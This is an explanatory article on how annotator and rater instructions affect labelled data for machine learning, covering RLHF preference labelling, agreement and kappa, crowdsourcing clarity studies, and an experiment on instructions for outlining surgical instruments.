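# Annotator instructions for AI training: clarity, bias awareness and clarifying questions

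## How annotator instructions shape a model

Annotator instructions, or guidelines, are the written directions that people follow when they label data for machine learning, including definitions, rules and examples. An annotator might mark a photograph as containing a bicycle, a comment as hateful, or one chatbot answer as better than another. Annotators who score or rank AI answers are also called raters. The requester, a researcher or a company, writes the instructions and receives the labels. Many annotators are crowd workers, who take on short tasks through online platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk. Developers use the labels to train models and as an answer key for testing them.

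Survey researchers have known for decades that small changes in wording change answers. *Annotation Sensitivity* (Kern, Eckman and colleagues, 2023) cites a well-known example in which people answer differently depending on whether an interviewer asks if the government should "forbid" or "allow" cigarette advertisements on television. The wording of annotator instructions can affect labels in the same way, and a model trained on those labels then carries the effect into its answers.

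### From a written rule to a chatbot

Take an invented rule of one line: "Prefer the more helpful answer." A company puts it at the top of its instructions, and raters see a user's question with two chatbot answers and click on the one they prefer. Developers collect such choices for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method that turns people's preferences into a training signal. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, breaks the simplest version into four steps:

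1. Raters rank possible answers by some criterion, here helpfulness.
2. If several raters judged the same answers, the developer combines their rankings, for instance by majority vote.
3. The developer trains a reward model on the result. This second model gives any answer a score that predicts how well people would like it.
4. Reinforcement learning adjusts the chatbot so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

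Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used this method to build InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT. They hired about 40 contractors, who wrote sample answers and then ranked between four and nine model outputs for each prompt. A ranking of nine outputs gives 36 pairs. The reward model assigns a score *r* to each answer, and the scores stand for a probability:

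P(raters prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If A and B have equal scores, raters are predicted to choose each half the time. If A leads by 1.4 points, they are predicted to choose A about 80% of the time. Training adjusts the scores so that these probabilities fit the recorded choices as closely as possible.

That formula does not include the text of the instructions. The reward model receives prompts, answers and choices, so a rule affects the chatbot only through its effect on what raters do. This indirect effect is still strong. Raters preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Ouyang and colleagues said they had fitted the model to the preferences of a particular group, mostly their contractors and themselves, and did not claim to have captured human values in general.

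Two raters can both follow the helpfulness rule and still give the same pair of answers opposite labels. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives a real pair of answers to a user who asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One answer goes through the factors to consider in 356 words, and the other says in 53 words that it depends on the recipient's taste. A rater who thinks a helpful answer equips the user to decide will pick the long one, while a rater who thinks a helpful answer saves the user time will pick the short one.

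If two out of three raters happen to favour detail, a majority vote records the longer answer as the winner and discards the third rater's preference. Over thousands of such pairs, the reward model learns to score longer answers higher, and the chatbot becomes wordy even though nobody decided it should. Adding one sentence to the instructions, such as "if both answers are correct, prefer the shorter", might have made the chatbot more concise instead.

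Raters often disagree about which of two answers is better. Zhang and colleagues found disagreement on 39% of the pairs in one preference dataset and 24% in another. In a sample of these disagreements, the length of the answers played a part in 38% and 44% of cases, respectively. They then trained a reward model on the combined labels from the second dataset, where raters had scored answers from 1 to 5. The model's scores for the better and worse answers differed by an average of 1.57 points where raters had agreed and 1.22 points where they had disagreed, so its scores reflected little of the disagreement. The study did not vary the instructions, so it doesn't show how many of the disagreements a clearer rule would have prevented. Zhang and colleagues attributed most of them to personal preference and vague prompts, and fewer to mistakes.

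### Four steps to a label

Survey research models answering a question as four steps, which Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter (2026), in *Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning*, call comprehension, retrieval, judgement and response. Eckman, Plank and Kreuter (2024), in *The Science of Data Collection*, had earlier applied the model to labelling, calling the last two steps "integration" and "mapping". People can skip a step or go back to an earlier one, and instructions can fail at any step.

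**Comprehension** is working out what the question means. The necklace raters disagreed at this step because they interpreted "helpful" differently. A definition helps only the raters who read it, and Eckman and colleagues report that survey respondents tend to skip instructions and not open definitions, especially when they think they already know the concept. Few raters will think they need to look up "helpful". The 2026 course material therefore recommends putting definitions on the screen instead of behind a link.

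**Retrieval** is recalling whatever is relevant to the answer, which for an annotator includes the instructions. Suppose the company adds a rule on page six that an answer with a factual error can never count as the more helpful one. A rater may understand the rule when reading it but fail to recall it at the two-hundredth pair. Examples help recall, but selectively. In surveys, a list of common examples makes respondents more likely to leave out uncommon cases.

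**Judgement** is putting the retrieved material together. A one-line rule gives little help when two good qualities conflict. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who feels tired, has trouble concentrating and wants advice. A rater who puts accuracy first, one who wants users referred to a doctor and one who wants to calm the patient will each favour a different reply. Buyl and colleagues took 21 principles, had GPT-4o judge which of two answers each principle favoured, and compared the verdicts with human choices in two public datasets. The principles conflicted on 15–20% of pairs. Where every principle that took a side favoured the same answer, raters still chose the other one 28.9% of the time in one dataset and 14.4% in the other. These figures are poor estimates of rater error, since Buyl and colleagues picked the principles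 after the raters had chosen and an AI model interpreted them. They do suggest that the question "which is better?" leaves a great deal to each rater's discretion.

Tired or bored annotators may also stop judging early and take the first acceptable answer. Survey researchers call this satisficing.

**Response** means fitting the judgement to the available options. If both answers are useless and the screen has no button for a tie, the rater has to invent a preference, and the reward model is trained on it like any other. Layout also affects the labels. Kern and colleagues had 917 annotators label 3,000 tweets for hate speech and offensive language. They gave everyone the same definitions but randomly assigned them to five versions of the task that differed only in how the questions were arranged. Annotators marked 26.8% of tweets as hate speech when both questions were on one screen, and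 33.5% when they labelled all their tweets for hate speech before starting on offensive language. Models trained on the five sets of labels also differed, with balanced accuracy on offensive language (the average of the accuracy on offensive and on inoffensive tweets) ranging from 77.2% to 80.2%. If a comparison of two sets of instructions also changes the screen, the layout could account for some of the difference.

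### Three meanings of quality

Requesters judge labels in three ways, and a change to the instructions can improve one of them and damage another.

Agreement is how often annotators give the same item the same label, whether or not the label is right. The InstructGPT contractors agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues call that rate quite high, though two people choosing at random between two options would agree half the time.

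Accuracy is how often annotators match the reference labels, which the requester treats as correct and which usually come from the requester or an expert. Accuracy is therefore only as good as those labels. Eckman and colleagues (2026) distinguish whether a label is correct from whether it reflects the concept at all. For example, a company could define helpfulness as length, write reference labels to match and report near-perfect accuracy without measuring helpfulness.

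The third meaning is the performance of the trained model. For a reward model, this may be how well it predicts the choices of raters whose choices were not in its training data. In the InstructGPT work, reward models predicted the choices of raters in their training data 72.4% of the time, and those of other raters 69.6% of the time. For the chatbot, performance may mean how useful or how toxic its answers are.

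An instruction can raise agreement between raters while lowering their accuracy. Suppose two raters judge the same 100 pairs of answers, and the correct choice in each pair is the answer an expert finds more helpful. Each rater chooses correctly 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. They will agree when both are right (0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64) or both are wrong (0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04), so on about 68 pairs. The requester thinks this is too low and adds a rule that raters must always choose the longer answer. Agreement rises to 100%, but if the longer answer is better in only 60 of the 100 pairs, accuracy falls from 80% to 60%. Hiring more raters and taking a majority vote wouldn't help, because they would all make the same mistakes.

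*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) treats a label as a measurement whose error has separate sources: the difficulty of the item, the annotator's lasting habits, and temporary conditions such as fatigue. Habits and fatigue differ between people, so they tend to cause disagreement. A misleading item can push everyone in the same direction, and a misleading instruction can do so across the whole dataset. In a set of 500 sentence pairs with four annotators each, ambiguous items had about nine times the odds of a wrong label. That figure probably overstates the effect, because Chew and colleagues identified ambiguity from the pattern of the labels and counted departures from the consensus as errors, so the two measures overlap.

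High agreement does not guarantee a better model. For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) collected ratings of chatbot answers from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. They trained models on the ratings using direct preference optimisation, which trains the chatbot on preferences without a separate reward model, and measured how far toxicity fell. Keeping every rating cut the toxicity score by 0.242, majority vote cut it by 0.158, and keeping only the answers on which all raters agreed cut it by 0.039. Much of that last result may be due to a lack of data, since raters differed on about 85% of the answers and the unanimous set must have been small. A fairer comparison is between averaging each answer's ratings and taking only the first rater's score, because both leave one rating per answer. Averaging cut the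 toxicity score by 0.229, and using the first rater's score cut it by 0.146. The minority ratings seem to have held information that the model could use.

### Kappa

Raw agreement flatters annotators when one label is much more common than the other. Kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the chance agreement. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level. Suppose two annotators each mark 30 of 100 answers as harmful, and their labels fall like this:

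| | Second annotator: harmful | Second annotator: harmless |
|---|---|---|
| **First annotator: harmful** | 20 | 10 |
| **First annotator: harmless** | 10 | 60 |

They agree on 80 answers, so p_o is 0.80. If each had assigned the same number of each label at random, both would have said "harmful" with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 and "harmless" with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. Chance agreement is the sum, 0.58. Kappa is then (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.22 / 0.42, or about 0.52, which means the annotators achieved roughly half of the possible agreement beyond chance.

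If each annotator marks only 10 answers as harmful, the same 80% agreement means that the two never agreed on a harmful answer. Chance agreement is then 0.82, and kappa falls slightly below zero. For the two preference collections above, Zhang and colleagues report kappas of 0.268 and 0.389, using a weighted version that penalises large disagreements more than small ones. Kappa measures only agreement, however, so the raters who always chose the longer answer would look perfectly consistent despite their errors.

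### Whose judgement the requester wants

A low kappa is a problem in prescriptive labelling, where annotators apply the requester's rules whatever they think themselves. It may not be a problem in descriptive labelling, where annotators report their own judgement and the requester keeps their disagreement as information.

Many instructions leave annotators to guess whose standards to apply. Coyne cites OpenAI's instructions for InstructGPT, which told raters to check that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". Raters could read this as asking for company policy, their personal opinion or the standards of the wider community, and the data would mix all three. Coyne suggests that such vagueness partly explains the low agreement among annotators in this field. Researchers could test this plausible conjecture by giving different instructions to comparable groups of annotators and comparing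 the labels.

Experiments of that kind and records from working annotation projects can help a requester decide how much to write, whether to mention bias, and whether to take questions from annotators.

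## What makes instructions clear and easy to remember

Most research on clear instructions comes from crowdsourcing platforms, where workers often have little guidance besides the text. Some studies ask workers how clear a task looks, while others measure how well they do it, and the results can differ. *TaskLint* (Manam, Thomas and Quinn, 2022) gives the example "Find the latitude and longitude of Washington", which is easy to read but leaves workers to guess whether it means the state or the capital, and which point within it to use.

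### What workers call clear

*Clarity is a Worthwhile Quality* (Gadiraju, Yang and Bozzon, 2017) divides clarity into two parts. Goal clarity is how well workers understand what they should produce, and role clarity is how well they understand the steps for producing it. If the task is to find bicycles in photographs, a worker who doesn't know whether tricycles count lacks goal clarity, and one who doesn't know whether to draw a box or tick a button lacks role clarity.

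In a survey of 100 workers on the platform CrowdFlower, about half said that up to 30% of their tasks were unclear, and 14% said that more than 60% were. About 27% said they completed more than half of the unclear tasks they came across, so a requester may receive a full set of labels from people who were partly guessing.

Gadiraju and colleagues had five workers score each of 7,100 task descriptions, which requesters had posted on Mechanical Turk in 2013 and 2014, from 1 to 5. The average was 3.77 for overall clarity and 3.76 for both goal and role clarity. Overall clarity correlated strongly with goal clarity (0.85) and role clarity (0.86), but each worker gave all the scores on one form, so the correlations may partly reflect a single general impression of the task.

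They also trained a statistical model to predict the scores from features of the descriptions. Longer descriptions, more keywords and more images went with higher scores, and links to outside pages went with lower ones. The title's readability predicted scores better than the description's did. Long words in a title went with lower scores, but long sentences went with higher ones. Surveys and verification tasks scored higher than tasks that called for interpretation.

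The model's predictions missed by 0.40 points on average, which Gadiraju and colleagues describe as accurate. But the scores varied little, with a standard deviation of 0.53. If they followed a bell curve, always guessing the average score would have missed by about 0.42. The features therefore seem to explain only a small part of what makes a description look clear, and adding an image to a confusing task won't necessarily help.

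### Testing the usual advice

Gadiraju and colleagues did not check whether workers did better on the tasks they found clearer. Wu and Quinn (2017) studied both workers' perceptions and their results in *Confusing the Crowd*. They began with seven practices that guides for requesters commonly recommend, such as using bullet points and giving examples.

In their first study, workers looked at screenshots of 135 Mechanical Turk tasks, each from a different requester. Three workers scored each task from 1 to 5. The average scores were 4.25 for vocabulary, 4.07 for logical order and 3.99 for how well the task specified the data it wanted. Workers' confidence that they could answer correctly was lower, averaging 3.60. Scores for data specification accounted for 49% of the variation in confidence, compared with 24% for logical order. The workers didn't do the tasks, so these figures reflect their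 opinions, not their accuracy.

An expert then checked the same tasks against the seven practices. Most requesters had followed the practices that applied, but 77% did not explain how they would decide whether to accept or reject the work. This matters to workers because Mechanical Turk does not pay them for rejected work. Wu and Quinn had expected worse instructions overall. They suspect survivorship bias, because requesters who write poor instructions and get poor results may leave the platform.

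Wu and Quinn's second study was an experiment that tested eight versions of the instructions for one task, in which workers extracted information from a picture and entered shortened web addresses. One version broke all seven practices, and each of the others followed just one. Fifteen workers did each version. Wu and Quinn measured accuracy, time spent, enjoyment and uptake, the share of workers who accepted the task after viewing it. The table compares each of the seven versions with the one that broke every practice. All seven had lower uptake than that version. The accuracy column gives the size of the difference but not its direction.

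| Practice followed | Drop in uptake (percentage points) | Difference in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Use bullet points | 20 | 3 |
| Define what each entry means | 26 | 10 |
| Specify the format | 21 | 10 |
| Name the tools and methods to use | 18 | 30 |
| Give examples | 11 | 20 |
| Explain the criteria for acceptance | 45 | 3 |
| Make each question answerable on its own | 20 | 20 |

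Only the version with acceptance criteria had a statistically significant drop in uptake, which required a fall of at least 28 points. That version had 199 words, compared with 89 in the version that broke every practice, and Wu and Quinn attribute the drop to its length. The talk of rejection may also have put workers off, and the experiment can't separate these explanations.

The threshold for a significant difference in accuracy was 32 points. No practice reached it by itself, but some versions differed significantly from one another. Accuracy was 50 points higher when the instructions named the tools than when they made each question answerable on its own, and 40 points higher when they gave examples. Many workers had forgotten or ignored the request to shorten the web address, and both of the more successful versions drew attention to it. A third reported difference, of 40 points between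 naming the tools and explaining the acceptance criteria, doesn't match the table, where the difference is at most 33 points.

The versions did not differ significantly in time spent or enjoyment, but with 15 workers per version, the experiment could detect only very large effects. Wu and Quinn list trust among the outcomes they care about but did not measure it separately. They also asked workers to rate the eight versions by looking at them, with inconclusive results. Manam and colleagues, who include Quinn, later cited this work as evidence that clarity ratings do not necessarily predict accuracy. That caution is reasonable, but the experiment was too small to show that clarity ratings and accuracy are unrelated.

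### Common flaws

In *What Is Unclear?*, Nouri, Gadiraju and colleagues (2021) checked 1,332 of the Mechanical Turk descriptions from 2013 and 2014 for seven flaws. Five workers scored each description from 1 to 5 for every flaw. The researchers discarded the scores of three workers who had reported no flaws in almost every description they saw, and combined the rest. Their published count treats a score of 3, the midpoint of the scale, as a flaw. The last column below uses their data but counts only scores of 4 and 5.

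| Flaw | Score of 3 or more | Score of 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|
| No criteria for acceptance | 52% | 25% |
| Steps not specified | 50% | 25% |
| Resources, such as links or tools, not specified | 50% | 25% |
| Desired answer not specified | 47% | 31% |
| Format of the answer not specified | 41% | 23% |
| Important terms not defined | 41% | 34% |
| Difficult wording | 32% | 27% |

The most common flaw is missing acceptance criteria in the first count and undefined terms in the second. Many workers apparently could not decide whether the criteria, steps and resources were adequate, but had firmer views about undefined terms. The descriptions, including the title, averaged only 23 words and punctuation marks, so some of the missing details may have appeared on the task page.

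All seven flaws correlated moderately with a description being unclear overall, from 0.49 for an unspecified answer to 0.59 for difficult wording, so fixing one flaw would not guarantee a clear task. Nouri and colleagues also found little relation between length and clarity, although Gadiraju and colleagues had linked longer descriptions to higher scores in the same collection. Adding a missing detail probably improves clarity more than simply writing more.

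Three invented instructions for labelling online comments show what such details look like. "Mark toxic comments" does not define "toxic". A better version is "Mark a comment as toxic if it insults or threatens a person or group. Swearing at nobody in particular does not count." The instruction "Say who the comment is about" does not specify the format of the answer, so one worker may type a name and another "a politician". The requester could write "Copy the name exactly as it appears in the comment. If there is no name, enter NONE." The warning "We will reject careless work" gives no criteria for acceptance. Workers would know what to expect if it were replaced with "We check 10 of your 100 labels and pay for the batch if at least 8 match ours."

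### Finding ambiguities automatically

Programmers use tools called linters to find likely mistakes in code before they run it. TaskLint does the same for instructions. The requester writes a template with placeholders, such as one for a city name, and uploads the values to fill them. TaskLint fills in the template, runs language-processing tools on the text and the answer fields, and displays a question for each possible problem. The requester then fixes the problem or dismisses the warning.

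Each kind of ambiguity has its own check. A detector for vague language flags "a lot" and prompts the requester to be more specific. Another tool warns the requester if an answer field asks for a building's height without giving a unit of measurement. A language model compares sentences to find contradictions, such as an instruction to mark all fruit and vegetables followed by "Do not annotate fruit". If a task asks for the first adjective in a sentence, TaskLint warns that some sentences have no adjective and that workers need to know what to enter.

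TaskLint can detect 19 of the 25 types of ambiguity that Manam and colleagues list. It can't detect missing or wrong steps, because that requires knowledge of the task. Missing steps were one of the more common flaws in the first count above.

To test TaskLint, Manam and colleagues recruited 20 people who had never designed a crowdsourcing task. To avoid supplying the wording themselves, the researchers gave participants the answers that workers should produce for three web searches, for example about winners of the Turing Award in computing, and asked them to write instructions that would lead to those answers. The participants then revised all 60 sets of instructions using TaskLint's warnings, and 439 Mechanical Turk workers followed either an original or a revised version.

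The odds of a correct answer were 1.58 times as high with the revised instructions. If half the answers had been correct before, about 61% would be correct afterwards. The median completion time fell by about 6%. However, no group revised its instructions without TaskLint, so some of the improvement may have come from making a second attempt at writing them. The tasks were web searches with definite answers, and judgements such as whether a comment is hateful might benefit less.

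Participants found 154 of the 330 warnings useful. They accepted 12 of the 15 about missing units but only 1 of the 14 about contradictions. TaskLint's components date from 2022 or earlier, so its results on contradictions are a poor guide to what current language models could catch. In other systems, workers report ambiguities instead, which takes more of their time, but the reports come from people who are trying to do the task.

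### Adding examples

One of the most common pieces of advice to requesters is to add examples, and in Wu and Quinn's experiment examples seemed to help workers notice an easily missed step. They may help less when the judgement itself is difficult. *Investigating Causal Effects of Instructions in Crowdsourced Claim Matching* (2020) describes a randomised experiment in which 204 Mechanical Turk workers decided whether a fact-check was relevant to a news headline. One group read only the basic instructions, a second read the same instructions and written examples, and a third also saw an infographic.

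Each worker judged eight pairs about immigration to the United States. The group with only the basic instructions got 4.72 right on average, the group with written examples got 5.06, and the group that also had the infographic got 5.14. Guessing would average 4. Neither gain was significant at the 5% level, but the experiment was too small to rule out a gain of nearly one correct answer. Adding the infographic to the written examples made no clear difference, though a better picture might have helped more. The next section covers an experiment on surgical images that tested pictures against longer text.

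Agreement fell from a kappa of 0.23 with the basic instructions to 0.15 with written examples and 0.16 with both the examples and the infographic. This doesn't necessarily mean that the examples confused people. On one pair, 23% of the group with basic instructions chose the reference label, compared with 33% of the group with the infographic. Agreement on that pair fell because fewer workers made the same mistake.

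It's also debatable how many of these were mistakes. The researchers set the reference labels by discussion, and by majority vote when they could not agree. They counted a headline about a surge of hepatitis A at the border as relevant to a claim that blamed undocumented immigrants for an outbreak in San Diego. But they did not count a headline about the risk of measles outbreaks in Texas cities as relevant to a claim that blamed immigrants for measles. A worker could reasonably treat the two pairs alike. If the requester's own idea of relevance is this hard to define, a few examples may not convey it.

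The clearest result was a difference in confidence, which averaged 1.4 on a five-point scale with the basic instructions and between 2.2 and 2.3 in the two groups with examples. The researchers concluded that examples made workers more confident without making them more accurate, which would be a problem for any requester who uses confidence to decide which labels to trust. But an average of 1.4 would mean that workers with the basic instructions had almost no confidence in their answers, which is surprising. The paper lists "Extremely confident" as the first option and doesn't give the number assigned to each. If "Extremely confident" was 1, the examples made workers less confident.

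### Practising the rules before the work

Workers can also practise applying a rule and find out whether they have understood it. *Effective Crowd Annotation for Relation Extraction* (Liu, Soderland and colleagues, 2016) introduced a procedure for this called gated instruction. Workers read a sentence and marked relationships between a person and a place, such as where someone was born or had lived. The official rules allowed only relationships the sentence stated directly. If a sentence said a woman worked in Chicago, for example, marking Chicago as her home was an error, even though she probably lived there.

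The procedure had three stages:

1. In a tutorial, workers read the definition of each relationship and labelled practice sentences. They learned straight away whether they were right, with an explanation, and could not continue until they had corrected every mistake.
2. They then labelled five test sentences that people often got wrong if they had not understood the rules. Workers received the correct answers to any they missed, and those who failed most of the five could not go on.
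3. The real work came in batches of 20 sentences. Some batches contained five hidden test sentences, frequently at first and then less often. Workers had to get at least 80% of the last ten test sentences right to stay.

In 2014, another research team had collected labels for 10,000 of the sentences, using hidden test questions and a majority vote of five workers. Liu and colleagues had workers label the same sentences under gated instruction and checked a random sample of 200 by hand. Precision, the share of marked relationships that were correct, rose from 0.50 to 0.77. Recall, the share of true relationships that workers found, rose from 0.70 to 0.78. The larger gain in precision is consistent with workers having learned to stop marking plausible guesses. Pairs of workers agreed on 88% of sentences on average.

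The better labels also produced a better model. Liu and colleagues started with a system trained on about 700,000 automatically labelled examples. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.40. Adding the earlier team's labels raised it to 0.43, and adding Liu and colleagues' labels for the same sentences raised it to 0.47. They also found that one label per sentence from a trained worker was more effective than a majority vote, so training workers could be worth the time.

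These comparisons show that the whole procedure worked better than the earlier one, but not which part was responsible. The tutorial may have taught workers the rules, or the tests may have removed those who would have done badly. An experiment could separate these effects by giving all workers the same tests but only half the workers the tutorial.

The procedure also didn't measure what workers remembered, because they could open the definitions through a link at any time. A correct answer to a hidden test question might come from memory or from looking up the rule. Liu and colleagues remark that workers who started with high accuracy kept it up throughout the session, which fits either explanation. The claim-matching experiment also had a comprehension test, given before the real work began, and 56 of the 260 people who started failed it. None of these studies separated remembering a rule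 from understanding it or having it on the screen. A researcher could do this by removing the link for a random half of the workers after the tutorial, then comparing the two groups on later sentences that depend on a particular rule.

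## Longer text against pictures in labelling surgical images

In the claim-matching experiment, an infographic made no clear difference to workers judging text. Rädsch, Reinke and colleagues (2022) tested pictures in the instructions for a visual task, in which annotators outlined surgical instruments in still frames from videos of keyhole surgery. Researchers use such outlines to test software that recognises instruments. The paper, *Labeling instructions matter in biomedical image analysis*, was published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2023.

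Rädsch and colleagues chose 234 frames. They picked 116 by hand, mostly to include difficulties such as motion blur, poor lighting and overlapping instruments, and drew the rest at random. Four professional annotation companies and Mechanical Turk each labelled every frame four times with each of three versions of the instructions, producing 14,040 labelled images.

The 156 professional annotators labelled 72 images each, and the 708 crowd workers labelled about four each. Every annotator saw only one version of the instructions, so each company had an average of 13 annotators per version.

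### Three versions of the instructions

All three versions were sets of slides with the same design and one piece of information per slide.

| Version | Slides | Words | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal text | 7 | 168 | Definitions, examples and the most common cases |
| Extended text | 10 | 446 | Fuller descriptions, counterexamples and uncommon cases |
| Extended text with pictures | 16 | 961 | The extended text and captioned pictures, including rare cases |

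The minimal text defined a medical instrument as a long, rigid object placed inside the patient and controlled from outside, and gave examples such as scalpels and graspers. An annotator who read only this might also outline a surgical needle. The extended text excluded needles, because the surgeon moves them with another instrument. It also excluded bandages, flexible tubes and metal clips.

Some instruments have holes, and the minimal text told annotators to count a hole as part of the instrument. The extended text explained what qualifies as a hole and added an exception for trocars, the tubes through which surgeons pass other instruments into the abdomen. When the camera is inside a trocar, the tube can surround most of the view, so under the ordinary rule annotators would have to mark everything visible through it as part of the trocar.

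The third version showed these rules applied to real frames. In one picture, a red cross marked a needle, and the caption explained that the needle was not a medical instrument.

### Scoring an outline

Rädsch and colleagues compared each outline with a reference outline using the Dice score, which measures how far two areas overlap:

Dice = 2|A∩B| / (|A| + |B|)

Here |A| is the number of pixels inside the annotator's outline, |B| is the number inside the reference outline, and |A∩B| is the number inside both. If the annotator's outline contains 100 pixels, the reference outline contains 80, and they share 72, the score is 2 × 72 / (100 + 80) = 144 / 180 = 0.80. Identical outlines score 1, and outlines with no pixels in common score 0.

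A score of zero counted as a severe error, meaning that the annotator had missed an instrument altogether or outlined something else, such as a bandage. A careless edge around an instrument lowered the score only a little. The researchers therefore analysed the chance that an image contained a severe error separately from the quality of the outlines when annotators had found the instrument.

### Pictures reduced severe errors

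The table gives the median change across the five providers, with the lowest and highest changes in brackets. The last row refers to the interquartile range, the width of the middle half of the scores.

| | Extended text compared with minimal text | Pictures compared with extended text |
|---|---|---|
| Severe errors | +0.4% (−31.7% to +14.8%) | −33.9% (−52.3% to −13.6%) |
| Median Dice score | No change | +2.2% (+1.1% to +20.0%) |
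| Spread of Dice scores | +1.8% (−75.8% to +33.3%) | −58.3% (−84.2% to −9.1%) |

Overall, the extended text made no statistically significant difference to severe errors or to the quality of the other outlines, though a small benefit is still possible. Results varied a great deal between providers. One made almost a third fewer severe errors with the longer text, and another made 15% more. With so few annotators per provider, some of this variation may reflect who happened to work on each version.

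Adding pictures reduced severe errors at all five providers. The odds of a severe error were 0.37 times as high as with the minimal text, with a credible interval (the range of plausible values under the statistical model) of 0.28 to 0.50. If half the images had contained a severe error with the minimal text, about 27% would have with pictures.

Once annotators had found an instrument, the pictures did not significantly improve their outlines. The pictures seem to have helped people decide what to outline rather than how to trace it. That decision belongs to the comprehension step described earlier. Tracing had little room to improve, since the median company already had a median Dice score of 0.93 with the minimal text.

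The gains came mainly on difficult images. Rädsch and colleagues compared 15 frames that had at least three problems affecting the instruments, such as blur or poor lighting, with 15 that had none. So few frames cover only a narrow range of situations, but the comparison does suggest that requesters with mostly easy images should expect a smaller benefit than the overall figures imply, because the researchers deliberately included many hard images.

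### Professionals and crowd workers

Each provider labelled 936 images per version of the instructions. With the minimal text, the median company made 307 severe errors, while the crowd workers made 549 and had a median Dice score of 0.67. Pictures then reduced severe errors by 34.4% at the median company and by 13.6% among crowd workers. The crowd workers' median Dice score rose by 20.0%, compared with 1.7% at the median company, but it had started much lower.

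Under the same conditions, a professional's odds of making a severe error were 0.09 times those of a crowd worker. This gap is larger than the one between the best and worst instructions.

It's less clear why the professionals did better. They used a different annotation tool, and labelling 72 images gave them more practice than the crowd workers got from labelling four. Some crowd workers also made no real attempt at the task. In the follow-up study *Quality Assured* (2024), Rädsch, Reinke and colleagues classified about 20% of the Mechanical Turk labels as spam, meaning deliberately poor work submitted for the payment, and found none from the companies. Better pictures can't help someone who doesn't intend to do the work, which may partly explain why severe errors fell less among crowd workers.

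The researchers disclosed that understand.ai, the company that supplied the labels, also paid for part of the 2022 study and had employed Rädsch. As a supplier of annotations, the company could benefit commercially from evidence that professionals outperform crowd workers, but it has less obvious reason to prefer pictures over text.

### What annotators expected

Rädsch and colleagues also surveyed professional annotators at five companies. They received 363 responses and kept 298 after removing people who contradicted themselves or failed an attention check. Most respondents wanted requesters to spend more time and resources on instructions. From a list of possible causes of problems, respondents chose unclear instructions most often, ahead of trouble concentrating (50%) and poor data (45%).

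Respondents expected both longer text and pictures to improve understanding, but the experiment supported this only for pictures. The results don't strictly contradict each other, because the survey question was about how often extensive descriptions and written examples improve colleagues' understanding, while the experiment measured accuracy. An annotator could feel better informed after reading about the trocar exception and still miss an instrument in a dark corner of the frame.

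The wording of the survey may also have inflated the complaints about instructions. Respondents read in the introduction that their answers would help improve labelling instructions, and the question about problems listed only five causes, plus a box for others. Still, professional annotators have seen many projects, so requesters have good reason to take their complaints seriously, though the complaints are a less reliable guide to which remedy will work.

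### Missing instructions in competitions

Outsiders often can't find out what instructions annotators received. Rädsch and colleagues examined the competitions registered for 2020 and 2021 with the Medical Image Computing and Computer Assisted Intervention Society (MICCAI), in which teams test their software on the same medical images. The society's reporting guideline asks organisers to provide their labelling instructions. Of the 96 competition tasks they found, the researchers excluded 20 whose organisers had a valid reason for withholding the instructions, such as preventing cheating. Of the remaining 76 tasks, 58 (76%) reported no instructions.

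Some organisers may have given annotators instructions without publishing them, but then nobody else can tell whether a program that leaves needles unlabelled is wrong or is consistent with the organisers' rule.

Rädsch reports in his 2026 doctoral dissertation, *From Annotation to Validation*, that after a review by a MICCAI working group, organisers of future competitions must now publish their labelling instructions.

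### Other explanations for the result

The researchers issued the three versions in a fixed order, from minimal text to pictures, with at least ten days between them. They did this so that nobody working from the minimal text could learn the fuller rules from a colleague. However, annotators could still have discussed the task with office colleagues who labelled the images later, and by the third round a company's staff might have known more about it. The companies also chose which annotators to assign, so an unusually good group could have received the pictures.

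These explanations probably don't account for the whole improvement. Severe errors fell at all four companies and also on Mechanical Turk, where workers don't share an office. If practice or talk among workers had steadily improved the labelling, the second round should also have shown some gain over the first, and it generally didn't. Randomly assigning annotators to the three versions and running them all at the same time would settle the matter.

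A more serious problem is that the third version added text as well as pictures. It had more than twice as many words as the extended text, including repeated definitions and captions that applied a rule to a particular frame. It also illustrated rare cases. The experiment therefore tested pictures and captions together, and the captions may have contributed to the benefit. No one received the minimal text with pictures, so the study can't show whether 168 words and a few good pictures would work as well.

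The longer text may have failed because annotators skipped the extra slides, or read them and forgot the details. Some rules were also hard to put into words. For example, one type of hole was an area surrounded by an instrument that would close "outside the image". A picture makes this much easier to grasp, particularly for annotators not reading in their first language, which Rädsch and colleagues note is common in international annotation work.

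The researchers also refused to answer questions about the content of the instructions, so that no provider would have an advantage. This made the comparison fairer but less like an ordinary project, where an annotator who doesn't understand the hole rule can ask about it. Answering a few questions might have made the extended text more useful or reduced the advantage of the pictures.

### Follow-up work by the same group

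Annotation companies usually have experienced staff review and correct labels before delivery. In the 2024 study, Rädsch and colleagues obtained the labels from before and after this step and compared the benefit of review with that of better instructions. With the extended text or the pictures, review left the median Dice score unchanged at two companies and raised it by less than 2% at the other two. Review didn't help much with the minimal text either. Annotators with pictures and no review clearly outperformed those with the minimal text and a reviewer.

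One likely reason is that reviewers had the same instructions as the annotators. If the minimal text left it unclear whether to outline a needle, the reviewer had no better information. Review was more likely to improve images with poorly lit, overlapping or partly hidden instruments, where a reviewer can catch something the annotator missed. The researchers found this pattern using the instructions with pictures, so even the best instructions left errors for reviewers to correct.

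The study also found that the companies charged between 24.5% and 81.5% of what the same images cost on Mechanical Turk, including review. Prices depend on the project and on where annotators work, so other requesters may not see the same savings.

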